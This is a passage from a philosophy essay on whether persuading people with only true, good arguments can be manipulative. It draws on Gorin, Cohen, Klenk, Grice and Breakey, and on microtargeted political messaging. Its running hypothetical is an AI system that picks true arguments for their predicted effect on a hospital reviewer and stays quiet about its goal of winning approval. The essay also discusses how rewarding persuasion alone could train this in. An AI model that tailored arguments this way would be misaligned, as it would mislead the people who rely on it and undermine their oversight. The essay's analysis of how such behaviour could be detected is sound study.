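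Gorin's cases seem less threatening to this account if the listener's mistake can be about the speaker. In Trust Me, the speaker deliberately misled you about their honesty. Green's voters misjudged her priorities. This approach can also explain why these speakers use good arguments, which are excellent evidence that a person is reliable. Noggle could therefore agree with Gorin that a manipulator may use only good arguments and still say that manipulation always involves a mistake.

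The cousin's case is harder to fit into Noggle's account. The religious man may well have thought that his cousin was discussing theology in good faith, but he was persuaded by the arguments, not by trust in his cousin, and they would have been just as strong in a book. Noggle would have to say either that the man would have resisted the arguments if he had known about the inheritance, or that his mistake lies in what he did after accepting them. On the second option, it matters whose standards determine what counts as a mistake. Noggle's 1996 definition uses the manipulator's standards, while others prefer objective ones. A cousin who shared the man's bleak view of a godless life would not, by his own standards, be leading him into error, but he would seem no less manipulative.

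Dunstan's thesis *Manipulation and Influence* (2023), which develops Noggle's approach, gives a more everyday example. Bill and Ben are both candidates for a promotion, but only Bill knows it. Bill gives Ben several good reasons to leave the company, such as that it is a good time to retrain, and Ben leaves. Dunstan thinks that Bill has manipulated Ben using only good reasons. If so, Ben's mistake is easy to find. He does not know that he is giving up a chance at the promotion, and Bill's silence about this matters more than the reasons he gave.

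The hospital reviewer could be making either of these mistakes. The reviewer may believe that the system wrote the proposal to inform the decision, when its goal was to win approval, or that the five arguments are the most important considerations, when the system picked them for their predicted effect. But if the reviewer knows the system's goal, realises that it chose the arguments selectively, and is still persuaded, it is much less obvious what the mistake is, especially if the software is as good as the reviewer thinks.

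Massimo Renzo, whose account the encyclopedia also describes, thinks that manipulators exploit people's ability to respond to reasons so that they respond badly. Responding badly includes doing the right thing for the wrong reason. Perhaps the hospital should adopt the software because it would prevent dosing errors, but the reviewer approves it because of the supplier's record on outages. That record is still a real reason, so one would have to show that the reviewer gives it too much weight before saying that the reviewer has responded badly.

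### Are these speakers only deceivers?

If the problem is that listeners have a false impression of the speaker, perhaps Gorin's speakers deceive without manipulating. The bypassing view would then be unaffected, because it isn't a theory of deception. This reply assumes that someone can deceive without manipulating, which is disputed. Cohen (2023) defends this assumption in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* with the example of a grumpy man on a street corner. A passer-by asks him whether the street leads to the market. He knows the answer but says "No clue!" to avoid a conversation. Cohen thinks the man lies but doesn't manipulate, because he doesn't need to get inside the passer-by's mind or recruit them into a scheme.

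The speaker in Trust Me spends two months studying how to win one person's confidence, and gives that person a part in a plan. So the features that Cohen finds missing on the street corner are present here, even if the speaker is a deceiver.

It is less clear that the cousin deceives anyone. He says nothing about the inheritance, but Cohen argues that concealing a motive is not normally deception, since people have no general duty to reveal their inner lives. In another of Cohen's examples, Nicole needs a shelf and asks her neighbour Isaac to make it. Isaac, who used to be proud of his carpentry, has had a stroke and feels worthless. He assumes she wants help, but she mainly wants to help him. Cohen thinks Nicole manipulates Isaac, though kindly, and does not deceive him, because she does need a shelf.

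Cohen adopts Thomas Carson's condition that silence can be deceptive when there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional duty to disclose. In the hospital case, a sales representative could present the system's five arguments without mentioning their own goal and deceive nobody, because everyone knows what a sales representative wants. But a hospital would probably expect whoever drafts a proposal for its reviewer to disclose any stake in the outcome, so the system could be deceiving the reviewer by keeping quiet about its goal.

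### Is the plan manipulative, or each argument in it?

Gorin says that when the speaker in Trust Me gives you a sound argument next week, they are manipulating you at that moment. A more cautious description is that only the plan is manipulative, not the argument. After finding the journal, you would have good reason to stop trusting the speaker, but no reason to give up the argument or a true conclusion that you had checked for yourself.

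*An Elusive Concept*, from Cohen's 2025 book *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation*, describes a case in which someone is led to a choice by good arguments alone. Daphne wants Gabby to choose option D, while Gabby is indifferent between A and D. Daphne first explains the advantages of B, and Gabby chooses it. After a while C seems a sensible next step, and a little rational persuasion leads Gabby to choose it. Once Gabby is used to C, Daphne gives her the arguments for D, and Gabby chooses D. She never learns of the plan. Cohen calls this manipulation and uses it against Noggle because Gabby makes no mistake at any step and ends up with an option she never objected to.

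Daphne persuades Gabby in small steps, as Socrates advised in the *Phaedrus*, and gives good arguments for each one. But the arguments may not be all that persuades Gabby. If the case for D was strong enough to convince her, Daphne could have presented it at the start. Daphne goes through B and C because each choice makes the next one feel natural, and getting used to something is not a reason to go further. Noggle could say that Gabby's mistake is to treat it as one. Cohen's case would be stronger if the order of the arguments made no difference, but then Daphne would have little reason to plan it.

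Trust Me is a counterexample to the bypassing view whether the fault lies in the arguments or in the plan, because the plan never bypasses or impairs your reason. But the distinction matters to anyone checking a persuader's work. An overseer who examined the system's five arguments one at a time would find each true and relevant. To find the plan, the overseer would have to ask why the system chose this set from the 252 sets it could have presented.

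### Does understanding the listener make it worse?

Gorin's cases make it hard to argue that manipulation always bypasses or impairs reason, unless "impairing reason" includes giving someone a false belief about the speaker. Under that broader definition, a persuader who gives only good arguments could still be manipulating the listener. But Gorin's speakers all hide something or wish their listeners ill, so the cases cannot show whether understanding a listener unusually well is a problem by itself.

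Cohen's work comes closer to that question. Cohen quotes Joel Rudinow, who wrote one of the first philosophical papers on manipulation and thought that a manipulator relies on "some privileged insight" into the target's personality. Cohen's 2025 book builds on this idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it treats manipulation as a matter of degree, in which influence is more manipulative the more it resembles operating a machine. Getting into the target's head is one of six features that contribute to this. The others are intending to influence the target in a machine-like way, exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, lacking transparency, affecting the target in unwanted ways, and departing from what people expect in the situation.

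On Cohen's account, a detailed model of the listener would therefore count towards manipulation, though not decisively. On Noggle's, it would matter only if the persuader used it to induce a mistake. If a system understood the reviewer perfectly and used that understanding to keep the reviewer from misjudging the evidence, Noggle would have no reason to call this manipulation, but Cohen might consider it manipulative to some degree. Cohen also denies that manipulation is typically bad, so calling the system manipulative would not settle whether it had done anything wrong.

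Two examples in *An Elusive Concept* depend much more on knowledge of the listener than Gorin's do. In one, Michael thinks that Rachel should stop looking for jobs and take a master's degree. The advice is excellent, he gives it for her sake, and he plans to do the same. But he has noticed that Rachel compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does, so he speaks without enthusiasm to keep her from suspecting his plans. Cohen says that Michael is acting manipulatively even though he has no ulterior motive, but many people would call it tact. Because Michael also hides his plans, the example doesn't show whether using his knowledge of Rachel would be manipulative on its own.

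In the other, a beggar follows a family until they enter a shop that sells expensive chocolates. The father often gives to charity but would not have stopped in the street. In the shop he is in no hurry, his hand is already in his pocket, and his children are watching, so he gives. The beggar's need is real, his aim is obvious, and Cohen says the father acts on his own values. The beggar succeeds because he has understood the father and chosen his moment. But Cohen adds that the father would be embarrassed to eat the chocolates in front of a poor man, so some of the effect may come from social pressure.

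In another pair of cases, David truthfully tells Dina that a party would be good for her career, while hoping that she will bring a friend he likes. Cohen thinks this is not manipulation if Dina has asked David whether she should go, but is manipulation if David approaches her, knowing that she is attracted to him and may read more into the suggestion. The advice and the ulterior motive are the same in both versions, so the motive alone cannot explain why Cohen judges them differently. But the versions differ both in who starts the conversation and in what David knows about Dina's feelings, so it is hard to tell how much his knowledge contributes.

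Philosophers are still arguing about these accounts. *Manipulation*, an editorial by De Marco and Davies in the Journal of Practical Ethics, introduces an exchange between Noggle and Cohen, with four other philosophers due to comment in March 2027. To test the effect of unequal understanding alone, philosophers would need a persuader who states the aim openly, wants what is good for the listener, leaves out nothing important and applies no pressure, but who knows the listener well enough to predict which argument will succeed.

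## Does it matter whether an argument is chosen for its strength or its effect?

Two persuaders can understand a listener equally well and still choose different arguments, because one looks for the strongest argument and the other for the one most likely to persuade. In the 1995 article *Politics and Manipulation*, the philosopher Claudia Mills wrote that manipulators are interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". On her account, they care only about whether a reason works, so a bad reason may serve them as well as a good one.

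In the same passage, Mills defined manipulation as offering people bad reasons disguised as good ones. Gorin sees a tension between the two claims, because someone who cares only about what works will use good reasons whenever they work better. The hospital system did this when it picked five true and relevant arguments because the reviewer would find them convincing. If Mills was right about levers, the fault lies in how the system chose the arguments, and better arguments would not remove it.

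### Two accounts of indifference

Gorin has since built a definition around this idea. As *Gamification, Manipulation, and Domination* (2022) sets it out, a persuader manipulates someone by deliberately influencing them, without coercion, when at least one of these conditions holds:

1. The persuader believes the person lacks sufficient reason to do what the persuader wants.
2. The persuader believes the person has sufficient reason, but this is not what motivates the persuader.
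3. The person's reason does motivate the persuader, but the persuader gets the person to act on some other reason.
4. The persuader exploits a means of influence that does not reliably track reasons.

A Grateful Dead fan meets the first condition by lying about a concert's length to get a friend who can't stand the band to come along. The hospital system meets the second if its only goal is approval, even if the software is excellent.

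The fourth condition is closest to Mills's idea, but it is hard to apply to arguments. Arguments usually track reasons fairly well, since people accept good ones more often than bad ones. But arguments that a system picks for their effect on one reviewer track reasons only as well as that reviewer's reactions do. If the software had been worse, the system would have looked for five other true facts that the reviewer would like, and it might well have found them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises the question of which kind of reason an influence has to track, since there are many notions of a reason, including objective and subjective ones. For example, the supplier's record on outages fits the reviewer's concerns well, but may be a poor guide to whether the hospital should buy the software.

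Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, defines manipulation as using some method to get a person to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method reveals to that person any reasons for it. Klenk calls this influence "careless" even if the persuader plans every other detail. For example, a parent may be sure that a small child has good reason to wear a coat, and simply use whatever gets the coat on. Klenk would count this as manipulation, but suspects that it is often permissible.

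In a second paper, *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk turns the definition into a test of whether the persuader would have switched to another method if the first had not revealed reasons. Klenk describes a politician who wins office with good arguments for protecting the environment, though she does not care about it at all. She resembles Gorin's candidate Green. Her arguments did reveal reasons to the voters, but she would presumably have used a catchy song instead if it had won more votes. Klenk compares manipulation to bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is speech without regard for the truth. A manipulator may happen to give a good reason, just as a bullshitter may happen to say something true.

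Gorin and Klenk disagree about when honest selling is manipulative. Klenk imagines a marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine, but who does not care about the ends of everyone who reads it. On Gorin's second condition, a marketer who cares only about sales manipulates any reader the poster persuades. Klenk thinks such conditions are too strict, because only altruistic or mutually beneficial influence would meet them. Klenk instead considers why the marketer chose to list benefits. This seems the better answer for the poster, but it makes the verdict depend on the marketer's motive, which readers cannot see. A marketer who wanted to inform people could print the same poster as one who had found that lists of benefits sell more than celebrity endorsements.

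Klenk's test also has a problem when every available method reveals reasons. Klenk imagines trying to influence Mr Spock, the logical character from *Star Trek*, when the only way to reach him is through written proofs. A proof always reveals reasons to Spock, so the test seems to imply that nobody could manipulate him, which Klenk thinks is wrong. Klenk adds a second requirement, that the chosen method would in fact reveal reasons, but written proofs meet that requirement too, so it is hard to see how it helps. Much the same problem arises for a system that may use only true and relevant arguments. We can tell whether such a system is indifferent to reasons only by looking at how it chooses among those arguments.

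### The two selection rules

A persuader who has several true arguments and time for only one could follow either of these rules:

- **Weight rule:** present the argument with the greatest evidential weight.
- **Effect rule:** present the argument with the greatest predicted effect on this listener.

Suppose the hospital system has four arguments. It scores the weight of each out of 10, using everything it knows, and estimates the chance that each would persuade the reviewer. It also makes estimates for a colleague of the reviewer's, who has never worked through a bad outage and has no particular grudge against forecasts. (The numbers are invented.)

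| Argument for the software | Evidential weight | Chance of persuading the colleague | Chance of persuading the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would prevent many dosing errors | 9 | 60% | 15% |
| The supplier has had few outages | 5 | 35% | 70% |
| It costs less than the current software | 3 | 25% | 30% |
| Doctors can learn it in an hour | 2 | 10% | 10% |

For the colleague, both rules select the argument about dosing errors, so an observer who saw only that conversation could not tell which rule the system was following. For the reviewer, the weight rule still selects that argument, but the effect rule selects the one about outages.

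If listeners always gave each argument the weight it deserved, choosing arguments by strength or by effect would give the same result. Choosing by effect is therefore about as good as the listener's judgement. When the persuader has four arguments, the listener's mistakes may do little harm. But a persuader with thousands of true facts will probably have at least one that a given listener greatly overrates, and choosing by effect means using that one.

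Good teachers usually set aside any argument that is unsound or unrepresentative, then pick the one their students will understand most easily from the rest. An argument is representative if someone it persuades would probably stay persuaded after hearing the other evidence. A geometry teacher who knows several proofs of Pythagoras's theorem picks the one the class will follow most easily, and the class loses nothing, because every correct proof establishes the theorem. Teachers have to be more careful when evidence varies in strength. A history teacher may choose a soldier's diary over a table of casualty figures because pupils will understand it better, but should do so only if the soldier's experience was typical.

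Teachers leave out awkward exceptions when they talk to beginners. Breakey's definition of rational manipulation can exclude this, because it applies only if the listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission. Pupils in a first chemistry course know they are getting a simplified version, but a hospital reviewer reading a proposal has less reason to expect one.

The teacher's rule also supports the outage argument less than it may seem to. The reviewer understands the argument about dosing errors but doesn't believe the forecast, and a good teacher would try to answer that doubt.

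### When ignoring the listener means giving no reason

The reviewer's doubt may be reasonable. Someone who has seen several forecasts fail should trust the next one less than someone who has seen them succeed. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia's *Change My View* uses a simple model to explain how rational people can respond differently to the same evidence. In the model, evidence bears on a conclusion only through an intermediate belief, which people may start out holding with different degrees of confidence.

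In the hospital example, the intermediate belief could be that the software's warnings prevent dosing errors in practice. Suppose the reviewer and the colleague agree that buying the software is 90 per cent likely to be the right decision if the warnings work, and 40 per cent likely if they don't. The colleague thinks the warnings have a 50 per cent chance of working. The reviewer, who has for years watched doctors click past warnings, puts the chance at 10 per cent. Then a trial produces a result four times as likely if the warnings work as if they don't.

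By Bayes' rule, the colleague's confidence in the warnings should rise from 50 to 80 per cent, and the reviewer's from 10 to about 31 per cent. The colleague's confidence in buying the software rises from 65 to 80 per cent, and the reviewer's from 45 to about 55 per cent. If each needs to be 70 per cent confident to approve, the trial persuades the colleague but not the reviewer. Neither has made a mistake, yet the gap in their confidence in buying has grown from 20 percentage points to about 25.

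This is a good argument for tailoring. A persuader who treated everyone alike would keep citing the trial, which gives the colleague a strong reason but the reviewer a weak one, or none at all if the reviewer were certain that doctors ignore all warnings. It would be more useful to tell the reviewer that doctors must enter a reason to dismiss the new warnings. If that raised the reviewer's starting confidence to 50 per cent, the trial would then leave the reviewer as confident as the colleague. But only a persuader who knew about the reviewer's experience would think to mention this requirement.

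In Freeborn and colleagues' model, narrowing the initial gap in the intermediate belief reduces the final disagreement, but not quite proportionally, contrary to their claim. Raising the reviewer's starting confidence from 10 to 30 per cent would halve the initial gap but cut the final disagreement by about two thirds. The evidence also moves everyone in the same direction in this simple model, whereas in more complicated models it can move people in opposite directions. This seems to have happened in September 2018, when Christine Blasey Ford and Brett Kavanaugh testified before a US Senate committee. The share of Americans who were unsure whom to believe fell from 42 per cent before the hearing to 22 per cent days later, when 73 per cent of Democrats believed Ford and 74 per cent of Republicans believed Kavanaugh.

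Freeborn and colleagues also analysed 3,051 discussions on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. They used a language model to label the strategies in each reply. Conceding a point was the best predictor of success, with a regression coefficient of +0.86, followed by showing empathy, at +0.39. Challenging the other person's assumptions had a coefficient of −0.37, and logical reasoning and evidence had a slightly negative one, at −0.16. These results are consistent with the model but don't show that it explains them, because few humans have checked the labels and polite people may succeed for reasons unrelated to shared beliefs.

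In one of these discussions, someone argued that a well-paid but unpleasant job is better than an enjoyable one that pays less. The successful reply began by agreeing that more money helps up to a point, then explained why it matters less after that. If the writer believed this, the concession showed the other person exactly where the two of them disagreed. A persuader who chose arguments for their effect would make the same concession whether or not it was true, because concessions are persuasive.

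So the defence of tailoring justifies using a listener model to find out what will count as a reason for the listener, but it does not justify the effect rule. The reviewer's reaction to the outage record may combine sound lessons from years of experience with the lasting impression of one terrible night, and a predicted effect of 70 per cent includes both. A system that predicts only whether the reviewer will approve does not need to separate them.

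### Arguing from premises one does not share

Sometimes the listener holds background beliefs that the persuader rejects. Suppose the reviewer thinks hospitals should buy from local firms. A lobbyist for the software thinks location is irrelevant, but the supplier is ten miles away. If the lobbyist mentions the address, the reviewer gets a reason that the lobbyist thinks has no weight.

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), John Locke described pressing people with the consequences of their own principles or concessions. He called this argument *ad hominem*, a phrase that now usually means attacking the person. Locke pointed out that showing an opponent to be wrong by their own principles does not prove the arguer right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the political theorist Keith Dowding goes further, and his ideal conditions for persuasion in a democracy rule out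 any appeal to reasons that the persuader does not accept.

John Rawls allowed people to argue from premises they do not share, under certain conditions. His 1997 essay *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* discusses citizens whose religion or philosophy seems to conflict with fair terms of cooperation in a democracy. Other citizens may reason "from conjecture", arguing from what they take those people's beliefs to be, to show that the beliefs are compatible with such terms. An atheist might argue that a believer's own faith supports toleration because God would not value forced worship. But Rawls required the conjecture to be sincere and not manipulative. The atheist must openly explain the argument's purpose and say that they do not share its premises.

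Schwartzman (2012), in *The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture*, develops Rawls's suggestion as a way to argue for public reason from within the outlook of people who aren't yet committed to it. Schwartzman answers the objections that the practice is insincere, that it is a form of cultural imperialism, and that outsiders lack the authority to interpret someone else's beliefs.

Only the worry about insincerity bears on how to choose arguments. On a literal reading of Gorin's third condition, the atheist is a manipulator even if the atheist discloses everything. The atheist wants the believer to accept toleration because it is just, but gets the believer to accept it because of a claim about God. The atheist also could not offer the argument under the weight rule or the teacher's rule, because the atheist thinks one of its premises is false.

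Rawls's condition changes what the atheist is asserting. An atheist who says "I don't believe this, but you do, and it supports toleration" claims only that the believer's faith is compatible with toleration. The atheist may have excellent grounds for that claim and can defend it sincerely. The believer learns something true about their own beliefs and knows not to take the atheist's word as support for the premise. This seems to answer Dowding's worry and probably Gorin's, though Gorin would have to revise the third condition to allow it.

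Disclosure weakens the lobbyist's argument very little. "I don't think it matters where a firm is based, but if you do, this one is local" is still useful to the reviewer. Suppose instead that the reviewer wrongly thinks the current software will lose its security updates next year. The lobbyist, who knows it won't, could use the mistake as a premise without stating anything false. But the argument would collapse if the lobbyist had to disclose not believing the premise, and why. Rawls's condition lets persuaders appeal to values they do not hold but makes it hard to exploit factual errors. Religious premises fall somewhere between the two, since the atheist thinks the believer is mistaken but saying so will rarely settle the matter. The effect rule does not distinguish values from errors, because an error can move a listener just as far as a value can.

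### Would the persuader drop a weak argument?

Klenk's test was whether a persuader would change methods if the method revealed no reasons. For a single argument, the test becomes whether the persuader would drop it on learning that it was weak. Suppose the system discovers that the trial behind the dosing argument was badly flawed, so its weight falls from 9 to 1. Only the supplier knows about the flaw, so the predicted effects stay the same. Under the weight rule, the system would switch to the outage record for both people. Under the effect rule, it would keep giving the colleague the argument about dosing errors. The test therefore distinguishes the two rules, which originally led to the same choice for the colleague.

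It matters that the listener cannot detect the flaw. A salesperson with a reputation to protect will drop a weak claim that customers can check, but only because it no longer works, so the salesperson is still choosing claims for their effect.

A persuader can also pass the test without caring whether the conclusion is true. Lawyers may refuse to use weak arguments and still argue for whichever side hires them. Finding out whether the hospital system cares about the hospital's reasons would require asking whether it would stop recommending the software if it discovered that the old software was better. That question is close to Gorin's second condition and to Aristotle's view that a person's purpose is what makes them a sophist.

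Observers can usually only guess whether a person chose an argument for its strength or its effect. Klenk suggests using causal models to detect manipulation, which is much easier with software because developers can run the same conversation twice. They could give a system a private note saying that a trial was flawed, withhold the note in the second run, and compare the arguments it presents to the same simulated listener.

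If developers reward a system only for changing listeners' minds, an argument's strength affects the reward only through the listener's reaction. The system can learn to avoid arguments that listeners recognise as weak, but it has no incentive to avoid weak arguments that they miss. It may still avoid these if other training has made it honest, or if it learned from listeners who judge arguments well and applies the same habits to everyone. Developers could instead reward persuasion only when a separate judge rates the argument sound and representative, which would roughly follow the teacher's rule. The system would then have an incentive to learn what the judge accepts, so the judge would need to be much harder to fool than the listener.

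Such a system may not itself be indifferent in the relevant sense. Gorin thinks that only agents capable of deliberate influence can manipulate in the full sense, and that algorithms do so only derivatively. Similarly, when a chef wears gloves to grip a knife better, the chef is still the one manipulating the knife. On this view, the test applies to the people who chose the reward and deployed the system. They fail it if they would have kept the reward after learning that it favoured weak arguments.

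In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) starts from the person being influenced and counts their behaviour as manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way, whether or not the technology involved has any intentions. On this view, the reviewer could have a complaint about the approval even if no human had been careless and the system could not care about anything. But someone would still have to show that an injustice took place, for instance because the reviewer had a right to hear the most important arguments.

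## Can targeting true arguments at each listener mislead?

A persuader who chooses arguments for their effect also decides what each listener will not hear. Mitchell (2024), in *A Too Intimate Internet*, describes a politician called Peter who has resolved to campaign honestly, without lies, tricks or false promises. He has reasonable, evidence-based arguments for his policies, but most voters would not pay attention long enough to hear them all. So he gathers data on the electorate and uses algorithms to show each voter only the arguments most likely to convince that person. He shows nothing to people who will never vote for him, partly because they might start preparing objections.

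Peter persuades people only by giving them reasons. Mitchell thinks he misleads them anyway, and uses Paul Grice's theory of conversation to explain how.

### What voters infer from Peter's silence

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, observes that people in conversation usually share some purpose and expect each other to contribute to it. He calls this expectation the Cooperative Principle and divides it into maxims, such as being relevant, being brief and not saying what one believes to be false. The maxim that matters for Peter is that a contribution should be "as informative as is required" for the purpose of the exchange. If two people are mending a car and one needs four screws, the other should hand over four, not two or six.

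Listeners rely on this maxim to infer what a speaker has not said. In Mitchell's example, a driver asks a passer-by the way to the station. The passer-by truthfully replies that it is at the end of the next road, but doesn't mention that the road is one-way and cars can't reach the station along it. The driver assumes the road is usable, because a helpful person would have mentioned the problem.

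Speakers can also fail to follow a maxim without misleading anyone. They can openly opt out ("my lips are sealed"), or break the maxim so blatantly that listeners look for another meaning, as with irony. Sometimes two maxims clash and the speaker must choose between them. Mitchell argues that Peter instead violates the maxim quietly, which is the kind of failure most likely to mislead.

Suppose some voters like Peter's plans for schools but hate his transport policy, so he shows them only his arguments about schools. They assume he would have mentioned transport if he cared about it, and they believe they have seen more or less his whole case, so they form a false idea of what he would do in office. Mitchell says Peter has "a multitude of faces" and is not merely two-faced.

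One objection is that Peter has to leave something out, since Grice also tells speakers to be brief. Mitchell replies that each voter sees the same few arguments over and over, in posts, advertisements and recommended articles, and that Peter could have used the same number of messages to present all his arguments. This reply would not work for a single leaflet, but even there, the need for brevity doesn't explain why Peter leaves out whichever arguments would lose him that reader's vote.

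Mitchell's argument is stronger for hidden policies than for hidden arguments. A voter loses little if Peter omits a technical argument for a policy they already know about, but if he never mentions the policy, they won't know they are voting for it. Peter could avoid most of the deception by listing all his policies in every advertisement and varying only the arguments for them.

It is also unclear how far Grice's maxims apply to campaigns. Grice wrote them as if the purpose of talk were to exchange information, and acknowledged that the scheme needed extending to cover attempts to influence people. A cynical voter may not expect a politician to be helpful. Still, a remark can imply something even when the listener doubts that the speaker is cooperating. In an example from *Strategic conversation*, Justin asks Janet whether she has been seeing her old boyfriend Valentino, and she truthfully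 answers that Valentino has mononucleosis. Her answer implies that she hasn't seen him, even if Justin isn't sure that she wants to tell him the truth. But Janet was answering a question, whereas Peter's voters haven't asked him anything, so they have less reason to draw conclusions from what he leaves out.

Even if Peter misleads voters, he may not be manipulating them. D'Ambrosio argues in *A theory of manipulative speech* that manipulative speakers secretly stop cooperating to further their own goals at the expense of the audience's. Whether Peter does this depends on which of the voters' goals we consider. He may be giving them good government if that is what they want, but he is getting in their way if they want to judge the candidates for themselves.

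### The politician who saves each policy for the right rally

Tailoring of this kind is older than the internet. In *Politics and Manipulation*, Claudia Mills described a politician who talks about jobs in a blue-collar neighbourhood and does not tell its conservative voters that he supports gay rights. He tells a gay and lesbian lobbying group about that support, but not about his plan to cut funding for AIDS research. He mentions the cuts at a rally with Citizens Against the Deficit. Mills thought this was acceptable, because no politician can discuss every policy at every event and it is reasonable to focus on what each audience considers most important.

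Mitchell and Douglas object that the politician isn't following his audience's priorities. The lobbying group may care about medical research as much as it cares about gay rights, and he avoids the subject because it would lose him votes. If he had followed the group's priorities, he would have had to tell it about the cuts. Mills's defence is good, but it applies to a more honest politician who would have mentioned them.

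To explain what he does wrong, Mitchell and Douglas list five features that can each make influence *pro tanto* wrong:

- It interferes with the person's autonomy.
- It leads the person into a mistake.
- It treats the person as less than a moral or rational equal.
- It harms the person.
- The persuader lacks the standing to influence the person in that way, for example because the decision is none of the persuader's business.

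They do not claim that the list is complete or take a view on which feature matters most. They think the tailored message plausibly has two of these features. The lobbying group may wrongly conclude that the politician has nothing important to say about medical research, and he treats his audiences as tools for getting elected. Whether the message misleads the audience depends on what they expect. A group that assumed every politician hides unpopular plans might not be misled, and the complaint would then be mainly about disrespect.

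Mitchell and Douglas also describe a woman who has just seen that a shop is closed but wants a man to think it is open. She tells him that it normally opens at this time, that it is a weekday, and that none of the customers he has spoken to today mentioned a closure. These statements are all true, and they are evidence that the shop is open. She leads him into a mistake and wastes his time, and on some views she also interferes with his autonomy, since acting autonomously requires a fairly accurate picture of the situation. She doesn't need to know anything special about him, because the same facts would convince almost anyone.

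### When the persuader believes the conclusion

The woman knows that the shop is closed, so it is easy to see what is wrong with her argument. Breakey considers the harder case of a persuader who is sincere. On Breakey's definition, a person engages in "rational manipulation" when five conditions hold:

1. The persuader is trying to convince the listener of a claim.
2. The persuader believes that the claim is true and rationally justified.
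3. The persuader knows of some accurate information that the listener might treat as important evidence against the claim.
4. The persuader deliberately leaves this information out, fearing that it would mislead the listener into rejecting the claim.
5. The listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission.

Anna meets all five conditions when she discusses abortion with Bob and keeps quiet about facts of fetal development that she thinks he would misinterpret. She would not be manipulating him if she left them out only to keep a good discussion on topic. The hospital system may not meet the second condition, since it would seek approval whether or not the new software was better. That doesn't excuse it. Breakey says arguments outside the definition may be wrong too, perhaps for the same reasons.

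Breakey gives three reasons for thinking Anna wrongs Bob. The first concerns consent. People who try to persuade others usually present themselves as frank and fully informed, because this makes them more convincing. Bob agreed to a conversation on those terms, and Anna has secretly changed them. Breakey says Anna's method fails a "sunlight test", because it would stop working if she told Bob about it.

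Anna also disrespects Bob's epistemic autonomy, meaning his standing as someone who can reason for himself. She has decided that he would reason badly, and has done part of his thinking for him. He loses the chance to be wrong and learn from it. Even if his new belief is true, he may give it up when he comes across the missing facts elsewhere. Anna could have mentioned the facts and explained why she thinks they don't matter. She would have risked losing the argument, but Bob might also have shown her that she was mistaken.

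Breakey's last reason is personal autonomy, Bob's right to run his own life. Even if Anna did reason better than Bob, she would not be entitled to make his decisions for him. People also value making up their own minds, as well as reaching the right answer.

The philosopher Stephen John defends something close to rational manipulation in climate science. He thinks the public has an unrealistic picture of how science works, so people who learn about normal scientific practices, such as excluding some data sets, may wrongly stop believing in global warming. He concludes that scientists have an ethical reason to hide those practices. Breakey replies that hiding them treats people's beliefs as instruments, and that it differs from a lawyer's duty of confidentiality because everyone knows about that duty. Breakey accepts that secrecy might be justified in rare emergencies. But secrecy leaves the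 unrealistic picture in place, as John acknowledges, so the next disclosure could do just as much damage.

### Who should expect a one-sided case?

Breakey's fifth condition excludes much ordinary persuasion. Judges tell jurors that the rules of evidence keep some facts from them. Salespeople and politicians are doing their job when they argue for one side. Nobody expects help from an opponent in a quarrel. A scientist need not bring up pseudoscience, and a speaker who is short of time can stick to the most important points, though this excuse doesn't apply in a long or repeated conversation. Teachers may also leave out facts that would confuse young children, because children have a weaker claim to autonomy.

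Breakey's exemption for politicians seems to cover Peter, whom Mitchell condemns. But voters who expect a candidate to leave out the case against himself may not expect him to leave out half of his own programme, or to show their neighbours the other half. If so, Breakey could agree with Mitchell about Peter and still exempt a candidate who makes the same one-sided speech to everyone. Neither Breakey nor Mitchell offers evidence about what voters expect. As people get used to targeted advertising, Peter's silence should mislead fewer of them, though how well they can correct for what they haven't heard is a separate question.

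Peter could also opt out of Grice's maxim openly. He could state in each advertisement that the campaign picked this message for this reader, and link to a full list of his policies. Labels that explain only why someone is seeing an advertisement would not be enough, because they don't show what the advertiser chose to leave out.

In other cases, the persuader's role is ambiguous, and the persuader may think the advocacy is obvious when the listener does not. Breakey mentions newspaper columnists, a best friend who sells cars, and doctors, who recommend treatments but also have to obtain informed consent. The hospital system could create or remove this ambiguity through the title it gives its five arguments. The reviewer would know to look for the case against if the title were "The case for the new software", but would probably assume that somebody had already looked for it if the title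 were "An assessment of the new software".

### Is the online setting to blame?

Marin (2024), in *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, accepts Mitchell and Douglas's argument but blames the online environment. Marin imagines someone who wants a healthier diet and finds two camps of influencers online, one recommending a high-fat diet and the other a high-carbohydrate diet. The camps disagree about whether LDL cholesterol or the ratio of triglycerides to HDL is the better sign of health, and both cite scientific studies. A layperson can't judge which argument is stronger, so their choice may depend on which camp they hear first. Marin thinks social media encourages people to trust their own reasoning on questions that require expertise, and that this person should stay undecided and ask a doctor.

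Marin's example shows that true reasons can mislead people even when nobody has tailored them, but not that tailoring is harmless elsewhere. Mills's politician misleads people at rallies, and Anna misleads Bob in an ordinary conversation. Mitchell and Douglas think the internet makes such wrongs more common or more serious, because it lets a persuader find evidence for almost anything and send it quickly to exactly the right people. Marin's advice would not help the hospital reviewer much, since the best-informed adviser available may be the system that wrote the proposal.

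A mathematical model in *Microtargeting, voters' unawareness, and democracy* (van Gils, Müller and Prüfer, 2024) gives Marin some support. In the model, an interest group knows whether the facts favour a left-wing or a right-wing policy, and it sends voters messages before they vote. A moderate group that must send everyone the same message tells the truth, because it wants moderate voters to know it. Voters who would back the same party whatever the facts therefore hear the truth too. If the group can target each voter separately, it has a reason to mislead these loyal voters, so they stop believing what it tells them. But targeting alone never changes who wins in the model. The wrong party can win only if voters also don't know the sender's political position, which platforms can make hard to find out.

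So in this model, a feature of the setting harms elections more than targeting does. The result doesn't apply directly to Peter, because the groups in the model can lie without penalty and he tells the truth. His voters also know that he sent the message, though they don't know what he sent to everyone else.

### What does a better listener model add?

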